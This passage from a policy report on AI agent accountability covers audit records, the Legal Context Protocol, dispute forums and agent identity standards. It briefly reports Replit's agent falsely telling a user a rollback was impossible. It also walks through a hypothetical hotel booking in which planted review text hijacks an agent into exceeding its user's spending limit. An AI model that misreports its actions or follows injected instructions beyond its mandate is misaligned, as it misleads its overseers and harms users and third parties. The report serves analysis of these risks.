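Agents' descriptions of their own actions are poor evidence. Neely warns that an agent will explain a transaction confidently but that the explanation is worth very little in a dispute. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. An agent's own records can help its operator find faults, but they can't prove to an outsider what happened, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz have a service separate from the agent keep the records.

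The proposal has two further safeguards. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record, and in what configuration. A transparency log, like those for web certificates, would prevent the operator from secretly editing Ana's instructions after she complained. Neither safeguard ensures that a record is true or that the records are complete, because an operator could register a false statement on time or fail to register an embarrassing one.

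Records of human decisions are also useful, since an operator may claim that Ana approved the room. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes a protocol, CHAP, that records approvals, overrides and handovers so that others can check them later.

### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

Kuehlewind and Birkholz took their proposal to the IETF and in May 2026 circulated a draft charter for a working group named AUDIT. The group would standardise the format of audit records and how organisations exchange them, but it would not decide what companies must record or how long they must keep it. In her request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kuehlewind said existing tools can't connect a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting action across organisations.

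The IETF's history of the request shows that it was declined on 6 July, but a session still took place at the San Francisco meeting in November. Its agenda allowed no presentations of particular solutions. It set aside time for the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and examples from consumers and cloud computing, followed by half an hour on the charter.

Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting on 1 December, mentions the session but no decision to form a working group. She thinks liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. Ana's operator and the hotel do not yet have an agreed format for exchanging evidence, so whoever hears their dispute will probably receive two incompatible sets of logs.

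### The terms an agent accepted

A dispute can also depend on the exact terms of an agreement. If the hotel changes its cancellation policy the day after Ana's booking, she may be unable to show which version her agent accepted.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) addresses this. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of arbitration, and the company Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026 with contributors including Google and IBM. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, it works like this:

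1. The agent downloads the terms before it commits to the purchase.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the file and compares it with the one the seller has quoted.
3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the fingerprint goes into the payment record.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either can recompute the fingerprint from its copy.

Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one small file with a link to the terms. Everything else is optional. With made-up values, a hotel that used most of the options might publish this:

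```
{
  "terms": "https://hotel.example/terms/v7.pdf",
  "atrHash": "0x5be1...c07d",
  "acceptanceRequired": true,
  "disputeResolution": {
    "method": "arbitration",
    "jurisdiction": "British Columbia"
  },
  "returns": "https://hotel.example/cancellations",
  "contact": { "legal": "legal@hotel.example" }
}
```

The Legal Context Protocol's options affect what each party can prove in a dispute. *Appendix E* of its draft documentation describes four levels. The first is only a link to the terms, which doesn't prove what they were in the past and so favours the party with better records, "typically the larger one". The second adds a fingerprint (`atrHash`) that identifies the exact text. The third adds the buyer's signature as evidence of consent, and the fourth adds a way to settle disputes.

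The fingerprint can't recreate a lost document, so Ana's operator has to keep the file. The protocol also doesn't record what Ana asked for. Her agent could accept the non-refundable terms against her instructions, and the signature would still be valid.

That acceptance may not bind her. Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* treats going ahead after finding the terms as consent, but *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding legal authority settles whether this commits the person behind the agent, and that consumer law can override the terms anyway.

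Accounts of the protocol also differ on whether it can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the AAA writes that the protocol never blocks a deal. Any such pause presumably comes from rules the buyer sets for its own agent.

Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* claims that none of more than twenty protocols for agent commerce deals with what happens when a transaction goes wrong. This slightly understates what AP2 provides, since its mandates and receipts are useful evidence, but AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

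### Who keeps the evidence

The operator has most of the evidence about what Ana said and what her agent read, but it is also the company she is most likely to blame. The hotel controls the booking record and has reasons to present it in its own favour.

An independent archive would help, but storing every conversation there in full would expose a lot about users. It would be better for both companies to keep their own records and send a third party only cryptographic hashes of them. In a dispute, each company would disclose the relevant records, and the decision-maker could check them against the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them since the hashes were sent. Both companies would have to keep the records at least until the deadline for claims had passed.

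Tribunals can also give companies a reason to keep good records by holding gaps in those records against them, as one did to Air Canada in the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the flight. Moffatt paid full price and applied on 17 November. Employees then said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

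Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims, and asked for $880 (all amounts in this case are Canadian dollars). The tribunal rejected one defence, which it summarised as the claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

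Air Canada also argued that its contract protected it, but it didn't produce the relevant terms. Daly (2024), an email discussion of *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quotes the tribunal's finding that the airline had therefore not proved this defence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Ana might have no such record, because nobody was watching while her agent worked.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on 14 February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 plus interest and fees, almost 15 months after the refund application. Business Law Today points out that courts don't have to follow the decision because it came from a tribunal. The chatbot also only gave information and didn't buy anything. The reasoning still carries over well to agents, since a company that is responsible for what its software tells customers can hardly deny responsibility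 for what the software does for them.

### Other forums

Most disputes should start with a complaint to the company. This costs nothing and can produce a refund within a day, but the company judges its own conduct. Many people will not take the dispute further, particularly if a chatbot rejects their complaint.

The EU's DSA also lets users of online platforms challenge decisions about content and accounts before independent bodies certified by national regulators. If a maintainer in the EU reported a defamatory post by an agent and the platform left it up, the maintainer could ask one of these bodies to review that decision. According to the European Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith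 but don't have to obey the result, and the bodies can't order the agent's operator to pay the maintainer damages.

A complaint form for victims of agents would probably fail unless operators had to respond. The EU had this problem with a website it ran from 2016 for disputes between consumers and online sellers. Sellers had to link to the site, which passed each complaint to the seller, but a dispute body could take the case only if the seller agreed. The site had two to three million visits a year, but sellers responded positively to only about 2% of complaints, so at most 200 cases a year went ahead across the whole EU. The EU closed the site on 20 July 2025 because it was used too little to justify the cost.

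Anyone who registers a domain name under .com or another covered ending must agree in the registration contract to proceedings under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). A trademark owner who has never dealt with the registrant can then challenge the registration if the name is confusingly similar to the trademark and the registrant registered it in bad faith and has no legitimate interest in it. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar transfers or cancels the name, unless the registrant goes to court within ten business days. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest provider of these proceedings, received 6,168 cases in 2024, and complainants win more than 90% of those that reach a decision.

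The UDRP is the most useful model for bystanders. A company that issues credentials to agents could require every operator to accept claims from strangers, and could suspend the credentials of any operator that refused to comply with a decision. Someone like Shambaugh could then bring a claim without having a contract. But UDRP panels decide a narrow question and never award money. Disputes about agents would involve much more complicated facts, and the scheme would not cover agents without credentials.

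Arbitrators can award money, but only if both sides have agreed to arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The software organises the claims and evidence, lets the parties check its summaries, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

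A simple disagreement about a room's price seems well suited to this. But Ana's case is unusual because its central exhibit is a prompt injection. The text that hijacked her agent could also influence the software that reads the file, so the human arbitrator would need to examine the original exhibits, not just the summaries.

| Forum | Cost to the claimant | Usual time | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
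| Company complaint | None | Days or weeks | Whatever the company is willing to do |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | $125 in fees for Moffatt, which the airline had to repay | Months | Order payment of up to $5,000 |
| DSA dispute body | None or a small fee | Up to 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | Recommend that a platform change its decision |
| UDRP at WIPO | US$1,500 for up to five names and one panellist | About two months | Transfer or cancel a domain name |
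| AI-assisted arbitration | Depends on the claim | Meant to be faster than ordinary arbitration | Make a binding award if both sides agreed to arbitrate |

### The hotel's counterclaim

Suppose the hotel and Ana's operator are both in British Columbia. Ana's bank has taken the $640 back from the hotel and refunded her. The operator has paid $120 towards another room for her. It believes the hotel planted the text that hijacked its agent, so it claims the $120 from the hotel at the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

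The hotel receives notice of the claim and files a counterclaim. It had held the room for two nights and resold only one of them, for $200. It also saved $40 on cleaning and breakfast. Its loss is therefore $640 − $200 − $40 = $400.

The hotel's terms require arbitration, but this doesn't help the hotel here because the operator was not a party to the booking, even if Ana's agent may have accepted the terms for Ana. The tribunal doesn't need the operator's consent.

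If negotiation fails, both sides submit written evidence. The hotel has a signed request that includes a signed digest of its body, showing that the operator's agent asked for this room at this price. The operator has the conversation in which Ana set a limit of $400. The booking site's records show that a stranger's account posted the planted text in a review, so the operator's claim for $120 fails.

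Ana's limit, the operator's best evidence, now hurts the operator's case because it shows that the agent had no authority to make the booking. Under an old common-law rule, someone who claims to act for another person but lacks the authority must compensate those who relied on the claim. The hotel can also argue negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did.

The operator has two reasonable replies. The first is that it only supplied a tool and Ana made the booking, so the hotel should pursue her. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's shopping agent gives this some support, but that ruling doesn't bind a Canadian tribunal, and Ana's agent ran on the operator's own servers. The second is that the hotel should have checked. This would be a strong reply if the request had included a mandate with the $400 limit, but it didn't.

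The hotel should win its $400 on these facts, although a tribunal would have to extend rules made for human representatives to software. If the operator doesn't pay, the hotel can file the tribunal's order with a court and enforce it like a court judgment. The case is worth bringing only because the hotel doesn't need a lawyer.

### Objections to these procedures

Consumer groups have long objected to forced arbitration, in which a company's standard terms take away the customer's right to sue. Agents could make this worse by accepting hundreds of such clauses that their users never see. Arbitration can be cheaper than court for both sides, as companies argue, but that only justifies offering it as an option. Under UK law, a clause that forces consumers to arbitrate claims of up to £5,000 is already considered unfair. LCP could help a little by letting agents read the dispute clause, so that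 users can tell them to avoid sellers that require arbitration.

Companies that appear repeatedly before the same arbitrators may also get better treatment than customers who appear once. In 2009, the National Arbitration Forum stopped handling consumer cases after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of concealing ties to debt collectors. The UDRP raised a similar concern because it lets the complainant choose the provider. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in 2001 that complainants won 83% of cases before a single panellist, whom the provider appointed, but only 60% before panels of three, where both sides had a say in the selection. Part of the gap may arise because respondents who pay for a larger panel probably have better defences. Random assignment and published results would make favouritism harder to hide. The AAA has its own interest, since it sells arbitration and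 helps to run a protocol with a field for choosing arbitration.

Machine-written claims could overwhelm any low-fee forum. Amazon faced about 75,000 individual arbitration demands over its Alexa devices, mostly from lawyers using online sign-up forms, and dropped its arbitration clause in 2021. Agents could file that many claims without lawyers. Forums should still allow AI-written claims, because they help people who can't afford legal advice. A small filing fee, refunded to successful claimants, would discourage the worst claims. Forums could also group related cases. If one planted review hijacked 5,000 agents, a single test case could decide who was responsible, leaving only each person's loss to calculate.

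Cross-border enforcement is harder to fix. If Ana's operator were in another country, the hotel's $400 order might be worthless, because a foreign lawyer would cost more than the hotel could recover. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than most court judgments, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, but applying to a court still costs money. For small claims, it would be more practical for operators to leave a deposit with a payment company or a credential issuer, which could pay the hotel directly after a decision. Honest operators would pass the cost on to their users, and collecting from operators outside such a scheme would be as hard as before.

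## Who should build and run the infrastructure

No company has an obvious reason to run a scheme that holds operators' deposits for small claims. Companies have more reason to build spending limits and payment protocols, because these attract customers. Chan uses this difference to predict which infrastructure private firms will supply and where governments will have to help.

### Chan's case for private provision

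Users prefer agents they can control, so developers have a commercial reason to build revocable permissions, previews of what an agent is about to do, undo functions, and alerts about misread instructions. Chan expects operators and websites to produce communication protocols and ways to tell useful agents from malicious ones, because they also gain when agents can deal with services and each other.

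Developers have less incentive to reduce systemic risks. If hundreds of hotels use the same purchasing agent, an attacker could hijack all the hotels' agents at once by planting instructions on a towel supplier's website. But a hotel choosing an agent is unlikely to consider how much its choice adds to this risk, so the developer earns little by reducing it.

Chan suggests addressing such risks with a circuit breaker for agents and shared monitoring, which would pool anonymised data from several companies to find early signs of a large failure. He expects companies to provide some of this to protect the industry's reputation, but rivals may share too little. In finance, US regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash, and the country created a council to watch for risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

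He sees only one task that clearly requires governments, which is providing a way to check official IDs. If a business wants its agent to show such an ID to a supplier, the supplier needs something like the government's public key to verify it. Private contractors can build the rest.

Chan also applies three tests to whatever companies build:

- **Security:** whether the system resists attackers and keeps information from leaking.
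- **Neutrality:** whether it works well for all agents. A website might fail this test by letting favoured agents make more requests, especially if it sells agents itself.
- **Interoperability:** whether it works with other systems that do the same job. An agent's good reputation on one platform might be useless on another, for example.

He is fairly optimistic about security, because companies led the move to encrypted websites and because demand for security rises after well-known failures. On neutrality and interoperability, he saw reasons for companies to misbehave but no evidence yet that they had. He therefore recommends monitoring. For instance, consumer protection agencies could test new agents, and cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses in how they use agents.

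If private infrastructure were failing, Chan would accept more intervention. Governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them, or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. He doesn't say how much evidence each step would need, which makes his position hard to test. He also warns that governments may lack the technical skill, that lobbying may weaken what they build, and that people may avoid it for fear of surveillance.

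### How the prediction has held up

Chan was largely right about what companies would build. MCP, A2A, AP2, Web Bot Auth and OpenAI's wallet all came from private firms. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes another example, a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

Undo functions fit his prediction less well. Replit improved its tools for restoring a customer's own app, but companies have done much less about reversing purchases and other actions that affect outsiders.

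As he expected, security improvements have come after the product. Many early MCP servers had no authentication, and the protocol gained better protections later. In August, NIST still said that early agent deployments put features and immediate value ahead of security.

Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Perplexity and Meta while developing its own. This is the conflict of interest that Chan described, but Amazon has other reasons for blocking them, so the blocking doesn't prove favouritism. Cloudflare has a similar conflict, since it decides which operators join its list of signed agents and also sells a browser service for agents.

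Interoperability varies by function. Many companies use MCP to connect agents to tools, but there are several rival formats for recording what a user has delegated to an agent, and a hotel that can read one format may not be able to read the others.

Systemic-risk tools are the weakest area, as Chan predicted. He cites an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* shows that members share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That could help developers fix a flaw their models share, but it doesn't give anyone the power to pause agents at several companies. The emergency stops that AISI and Anthropic used after the July incident covered only their own work.

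The US government responded that October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include building ways to stop an agent quickly, running drills and notifying the government. As in finance, the government acted after something had gone wrong, but this time it made the safeguards voluntary.

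### What the standards bodies have taken on

Many companies have handed their protocols to organisations that several companies can trust. These are often called multistakeholder bodies, because companies, researchers and public-interest groups can all take part, though not always on equal terms.

| Body | Work related to agents | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Signed requests, delegation, and publishers' preferences about AI | Anyone, with no membership fee |
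| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | WebMCP, in a community group, and credential formats that some agent schemes use | Paying members, but anyone can join a community group |
| OpenID Foundation | Threats to agent identity, and a standard way for software to ask whether an action is allowed | Anyone who signs a contribution agreement; members approve final standards |
| FIDO Alliance | AP2, and ways to link an agent's credential to its user | Paying members |
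| Linux Foundation | A2A, and MCP through its Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can contribute code; paying members have seats on governing boards |

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that the IETF and W3C duplicate each other's work less directly than people might expect. Even two IETF groups that both deal with bots have separate jobs. The AI Preferences group is working on a way for publishers to say how AI systems may use their content, including for training. It does not try to enforce those preferences or check who is visiting. The Web Bot Auth group is working on how to check who is visiting.

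The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group excludes identifying the users behind agents, rating agents' reputations and developing ways to detect bots that don't take part. Companies can therefore build and sell these services in their own ways on top of the group's standard.

Reaching agreement takes time. The charter called for submitting the main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the group did not adopt its current draft until that September. NIST says the FIDO Alliance's work on agent credentials is also at an early stage.

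The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that its AI identity group includes people from large technology companies, banks and security vendors, as well as independent researchers. One subgroup studies the gap between what users and agents expect of identity systems and what those systems can do. This work is useful, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix the threats it lists.

### Official identities for people, companies and agents

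So far, the US government has mainly encouraged industry. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards and open protocols, and NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps. The initiative also has the stated aim of cementing US dominance in AI.

US officials also need to identify the government's own agents. At a defence conference on 10 August 2026, Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares this to giving each agent a digital birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools that autumn. His proposal covers only access to government networks and data.

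The EU is building something closer to what Chan had in mind. Each member country must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is voluntary and free for individuals, who can use it to prove facts about themselves, such as their age. Ana's agent could ask her to confirm her name to a hotel, and she could approve the request on her phone. But the law requires the wallet to remain under the user's sole control, so it isn't clear that her agent could use it while she sleeps. She would probably need to issue the agent a separate credential in advance.

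A partly private system for identifying companies already exists. It uses legal entity identifiers (LEIs), 20-character codes that each identify one organisation. Financial regulators promoted the codes after the 2008 crisis, when they had trouble working out which companies owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, manages the system and accredits the organisations that issue codes. The issuers check each applicant against sources such as official business registers, and anyone can look up the resulting records for free.

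An LEI distinguishes between two companies with the same name. GLEIF also supports a digitally signed version, which can state that a particular person holds a role in the company. The towel supplier could use this version to check that the hotel exists and that Ruth Bell may buy for it. The supplier would still need a signed link from Bell to purchasing-07. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF and FIDO among the organisations working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents.

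The LEI system suggests that the state needn't run every part of an identity scheme. Regulators can require the identifier and supply the underlying records, while other organisations issue it. But only about three million organisations have an LEI, most of them because financial rules require it. Small hotels usually don't have one, and Ana can't get one because she is a private individual.

China has gone further towards state provision. In its split-knowledge design, two public agencies each hold half of the link between a person and an agent.

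### The dispute over identifying every bot

Some digital rights groups oppose giving websites better ways to identify automated visitors. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Journalists, researchers, archivists, accessibility tools and price-comparison services all collect public information automatically. If websites can reliably identify bots, they can admit a short list and block everyone else, including competitors, critics and people who haven't paid.

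EFF agrees with website owners that AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline, and that small sites may not be able to afford better servers. It calls protection from overly aggressive bots a positive goal. But it objects to cryptographic identification, because a site that accepts only approved bots could charge for a place on the list, and startups and archivists might not be able to pay.

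Website owners have several reasons to want control. Tech Policy Press' *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House* reports that libraries and Wikipedia are struggling with the cost of serving AI crawlers. Publishers also lose visitors and advertising when people read an AI summary instead of the original article. Website owners and honest bot operators both want protection from impostors.

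EFF's fear of overblocking is realistic. More than 340 local US news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to a Nieman Lab analysis cited by Techdirt. Some publishers feared that AI companies would copy articles from the archive, which was easier to block than the companies themselves.

That example also shows that sites can block honest bots without Web Bot Auth. Signatures add a practical way to block all the others, because a site can refuse automated visitors by default and still admit the ones it wants. The charter requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web in a document that was due in August 2026. Much will depend on whether that document gives sites advice they have a reason to follow.

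Limiting each visitor's requests would deal with overload and reveal less about who is visiting, but a crawler can spread its requests over thousands of addresses. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a July draft, seeks a compromise. It accepts that identifying each bot lets sites monitor and restrict bots precisely, but warns that this could harm the open web. In principle, a bot could use anonymous tokens to prove that it was staying within a limit. This would suit an agent reading hotel reviews but not one reserving a room, since the hotel may later need to find whoever is responsible.

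Some legislators want to make identification compulsory. Bailey and Vartanian (2026) report in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* that more than 300 media representatives went to Congress in September to support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. By their account, the bill would force anyone who uses automated tools to access a website to state who they are and why they are collecting public information. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures and found that nearly a quarter of the senior officials it covered had traded stocks in industries their agencies regulated. Reporters who had to announce such a project in advance might be blocked.

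New York has a similar bill. In August, EFF joined 18 civil society organisations in asking the governor to reject it, according to *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026). The objection to these mandates is stronger than the objection to Web Bot Auth, which operators can choose not to use. Malicious operators could also keep lying about who they are, even if honest ones complied. Identification is much easier to justify for purchases, account changes and other transactions than for reading public pages.

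### When companies that sell verification write the standards

Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, proposed Web Bot Auth. The IETF request that led to the working group listed Cloudflare's open-source implementation. Vouched, which sells identity checks, wrote a framework for agent identity and in March 2026 donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, another standards body. The foundation has since renamed the framework KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System.

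These companies know the problem well, and giving a design away lets competitors use it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) says that a task force of several organisations is now developing the framework. But a company that sells identity checks gains when a standard calls for more of them, even if it no longer owns the standard. In early demonstrations of KYA-OS, a merchant could verify the human buyer's identity, which is close to what Vouched sells.

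A useful test is whether someone can follow a standard without buying anything from its author. Web Bot Auth passes because operators and websites can do every step themselves. KYA-OS passes at its lowest level, which accepts identifiers that companies already use.

The bigger risk comes from the services that companies build around a standard. Ana's operator could sign every request correctly and still fail to get onto Cloudflare's list of signed agents. If many websites relied on that list, Cloudflare's decision would matter more to the operator than the IETF's specification. Websites could reduce this risk by accepting several competing lists. List owners could also publish their criteria and let rejected operators appeal to someone outside the company.

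People who would lose from a standard also have interests to protect. McKenna (2025), who runs the web-data company Sequentum, told the Web Bot Auth group in *Mission Critical Web Data* that blocking scraping means "blocking visibility" and would concentrate influence in a few hands. But she could make her case in public before the group had finished its work, and EFF says it has helped to defeat some IETF proposals. Neither would have had that opportunity if Cloudflare had developed the protocol privately.

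### Which model suits which job

| | Company-run systems | Multistakeholder bodies | State systems and mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers, directly or through higher prices | Members, sponsors and participants' employers | Taxpayers, or the companies that must comply |
| Who decides | The company | Participants, by consensus or vote | Legislators and officials |
| Who can be excluded | Anyone the company rejects or who can't pay | People without the time or money to take part | People without accepted documents, and those who need anonymity |
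| Who answers for failure | The company, mainly to its customers | Usually nobody for the standard itself; each company for its own product | Officials, if courts and voters can hold them to account |

Companies should build the tools that users choose between, such as spending limits, approval screens and undo functions for their own systems. Companies can improve these tools quickly, and dissatisfied users can leave. Governments still have to watch for poor defaults. Chan worries that companies may set spending limits too high or hide the undo button.

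Multistakeholder bodies are well suited to setting standards for signatures, delegation tokens and records of evidence, because these are useful only if competitors accept the same format. But these bodies are poor at enforcement. The IETF can specify how a hotel checks a signature, but it can't punish an operator that signs dishonest requests. Someone who controls access has to do that, as browser makers do when they stop trusting a certificate authority.

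The state should verify official identities and make companies cooperate on systemic risks. A law could require large operators to share certain data and test a common way of pausing agents. An independent body could handle the data, so the state wouldn't have to run the monitoring itself.

Remediation is the hardest part of the infrastructure to find a sponsor for, because the people who need it most are often not customers. Chan's analysis starts from what users and services will pay for. Scott Shambaugh, for example, did not choose the agent that attacked him, so its operator could ignore him without losing a customer.

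Suppose a complaints desk would cost an operator $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm, only $500,000 of it to the operator's own customers. Even if the operator counted its customers' losses as its own, the desk would leave it $1.5 million worse off, though everyone together would be $3 million better off. A competitor without a desk could also charge lower prices.

Standards bodies can't fill this gap alone. They can define a format for complaints or audit records, but they don't pay compensation.

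Governments have so far concentrated on larger dangers. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe federal planning that aims to limit the effects of AI failures on critical services and infrastructure. Hundreds of fake hotel reservations would be unlikely to qualify. Under the October practices, organisations should create channels for reports from affected third parties and coordinate with them, but the practices are voluntary. Their definition of a "control incident" also excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, so Ana's $640 booking would not count. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

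Payments are the main exception. Banks and card networks run dispute systems because laws and network rules already make someone other than the cardholder bear many losses. For other harm by agents, legislators could similarly require operators to answer outsiders' complaints within a fixed time and to pay when an independent body rules against them. Operators would then have a reason to fund the complaints desks themselves.

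## Why operators and services adopt these systems or hold back

Lawmakers could require operators to answer complaints, but for now most agent infrastructure is voluntary. The company that runs Ana's agent gains little from signing requests if hotels ignore the signatures, and hotels gain little from checking them if hardly any agents sign, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

### A model with two stable outcomes

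Suppose that signing costs an operator *k* and would bring it a gain of *a* if every service rewarded identified agents, for instance by allowing them more requests. If only a share *v* of services do this, the operator gains *a* × *v*, so it signs when *a* × *v* > *k*. Similarly, suppose that checking costs a service *c* and would bring it a gain of *b* if every agent identified itself. If only a share *s* of agents do, the service checks when *b* × *s* > *c*.

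If *a* = 10 and *k* = 3, signing is worthwhile only once more than 30% of services reward it. With *b* = 8 and *c* = 2, checking is worthwhile once more than 25% of agents identify themselves.

| Services that reward identification | Agents that identify themselves | Operator's net gain from signing | Service's net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −3 | −2 |
| 20% | 20% | −1 | −0.4 |
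| 40% | 40% | +1 | +1.2 |
| 100% | 100% | +7 | +6 |

Anyone who adopts the system alone loses money, and so does anyone who abandons it while everyone else uses it. No adoption and full adoption are therefore both stable, although everyone is better off with full adoption. From a mixed starting point, the result can depend on whether operators or services change faster. If 40% of services reward identification but only 10% of agents sign, operators want to start signing and services want to stop rewarding identification.

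The numbers are invented, and real operators differ. OpenAI began signing requests when Web Bot Auth was about two months old, presumably because the cost was trivial for a company of its size. Such early adopters make checking signatures more worthwhile for every service.

The threshold also applies only to the services an operator deals with. A towel supplier and the five hotels that buy from it could agree on a credential format and benefit immediately, even if no one else used it.

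### How one intermediary can tip the market

A company that checks signatures for many websites can change *v* in one step. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that Cloudflare's traffic data cover roughly a fifth of all websites. If all of those sites began rewarding signed agents, *v* would rise from 0 to about 20%.

In the example, that still isn't enough, because an operator would pay 3 to gain 2. But if just over one in eight of the remaining sites joined, *v* would pass 30%. Operators would start signing, the share of identified agents would pass 25%, and the other services would then have a reason to check. Cloudflare could also bring this about alone by offering free tools that cut *k* below 2, because a fifth of websites would then be enough.

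Default settings increase this power. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes how the company set all new domains to block AI training crawlers unless their owners chose otherwise. A default that admitted signed agents could likewise raise *v*, even if most site owners did nothing. Gmail's rules for bulk senders had a comparable effect on email.

Companies that detect abuse have similar influence. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for an IETF meeting, says that users, agents and websites have aligned incentives, but that anti-abuse systems currently get in the way. These systems treat automation as a sign of abuse, so agents are "guilty by association". Montti's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for trust in agents.

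An intermediary can also push the market the other way. In July 2026, Cloudflare gave all customers separate controls for search, training and agent bots (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). It also added tools for deciding which visitors get in and charging them for access (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). A site can use these controls to welcome identified agents or, just as easily, to shut agents out.

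### Tools that help their first adopter

The model applies only to infrastructure that depends on adoption by others. Some tools are worth having even if no other company uses them:

| Tool | What the first adopter gains alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Undo for its own files | Recovery from its agents' mistakes | Nothing |
| Internal registry and logs | Knowing which agent did what, and for whom | Nothing, unless it wants outsiders to accept the logs as evidence |
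| Agent IDs and signed requests | Very little | Services that recognise and reward them |
| Shared incident reports | Nothing, since it already knows about its own incidents | Reports from other companies |

Companies can also free-ride on shared reporting by reading others' reports without contributing their own. If 20 companies each contribute 10 reports, each one learns about 190 incidents at other companies. A company that withholds its reports can still learn about 190 incidents, and it reveals nothing embarrassing. Restricting access to contributors reduces this free-riding, but it also keeps the reports from outsiders who could use them.

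The best evidence on what developers have adopted comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025:

| Documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Lets users pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and IP addresses | 7 |
| Presents itself much like Chrome, from a home or local address | 6 |
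| Signs its web requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The researchers also found that 21 of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Makers of business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers.

This pattern fits the distinction between the two kinds of tool. A stop button is useful to the developer's own customers from the first day, while a signature is useful only if a website checks it. MCP needs other companies' support, but a developer can also use it to connect an agent to the developer's own tools.

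Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence, and only four developers gave substantive comments. They didn't test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation shows. The count of signers is also out of date, since Google and Meta began signing some requests in 2026. DataDome says 80% of AI agents don't use verifiable identification, which is close to the 23 of 30 in the Index that didn't publish both strings and addresses. DataDome sells bot detection, but its figure seems plausible.

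### When identifying an agent gets it blocked

Identification can also hurt an operator, which the model so far leaves out. Suppose a share *w* of services treat identified agents worse, and each hurts the operator as much as a friendly service helps it. The operator then signs only when *a* × (*v* − *w*) > *k*. If 40% of services reward identification and 15% use it to block agents, the operator's net gain is 2.5, which is less than the *k* of 3, so it stays unidentified.

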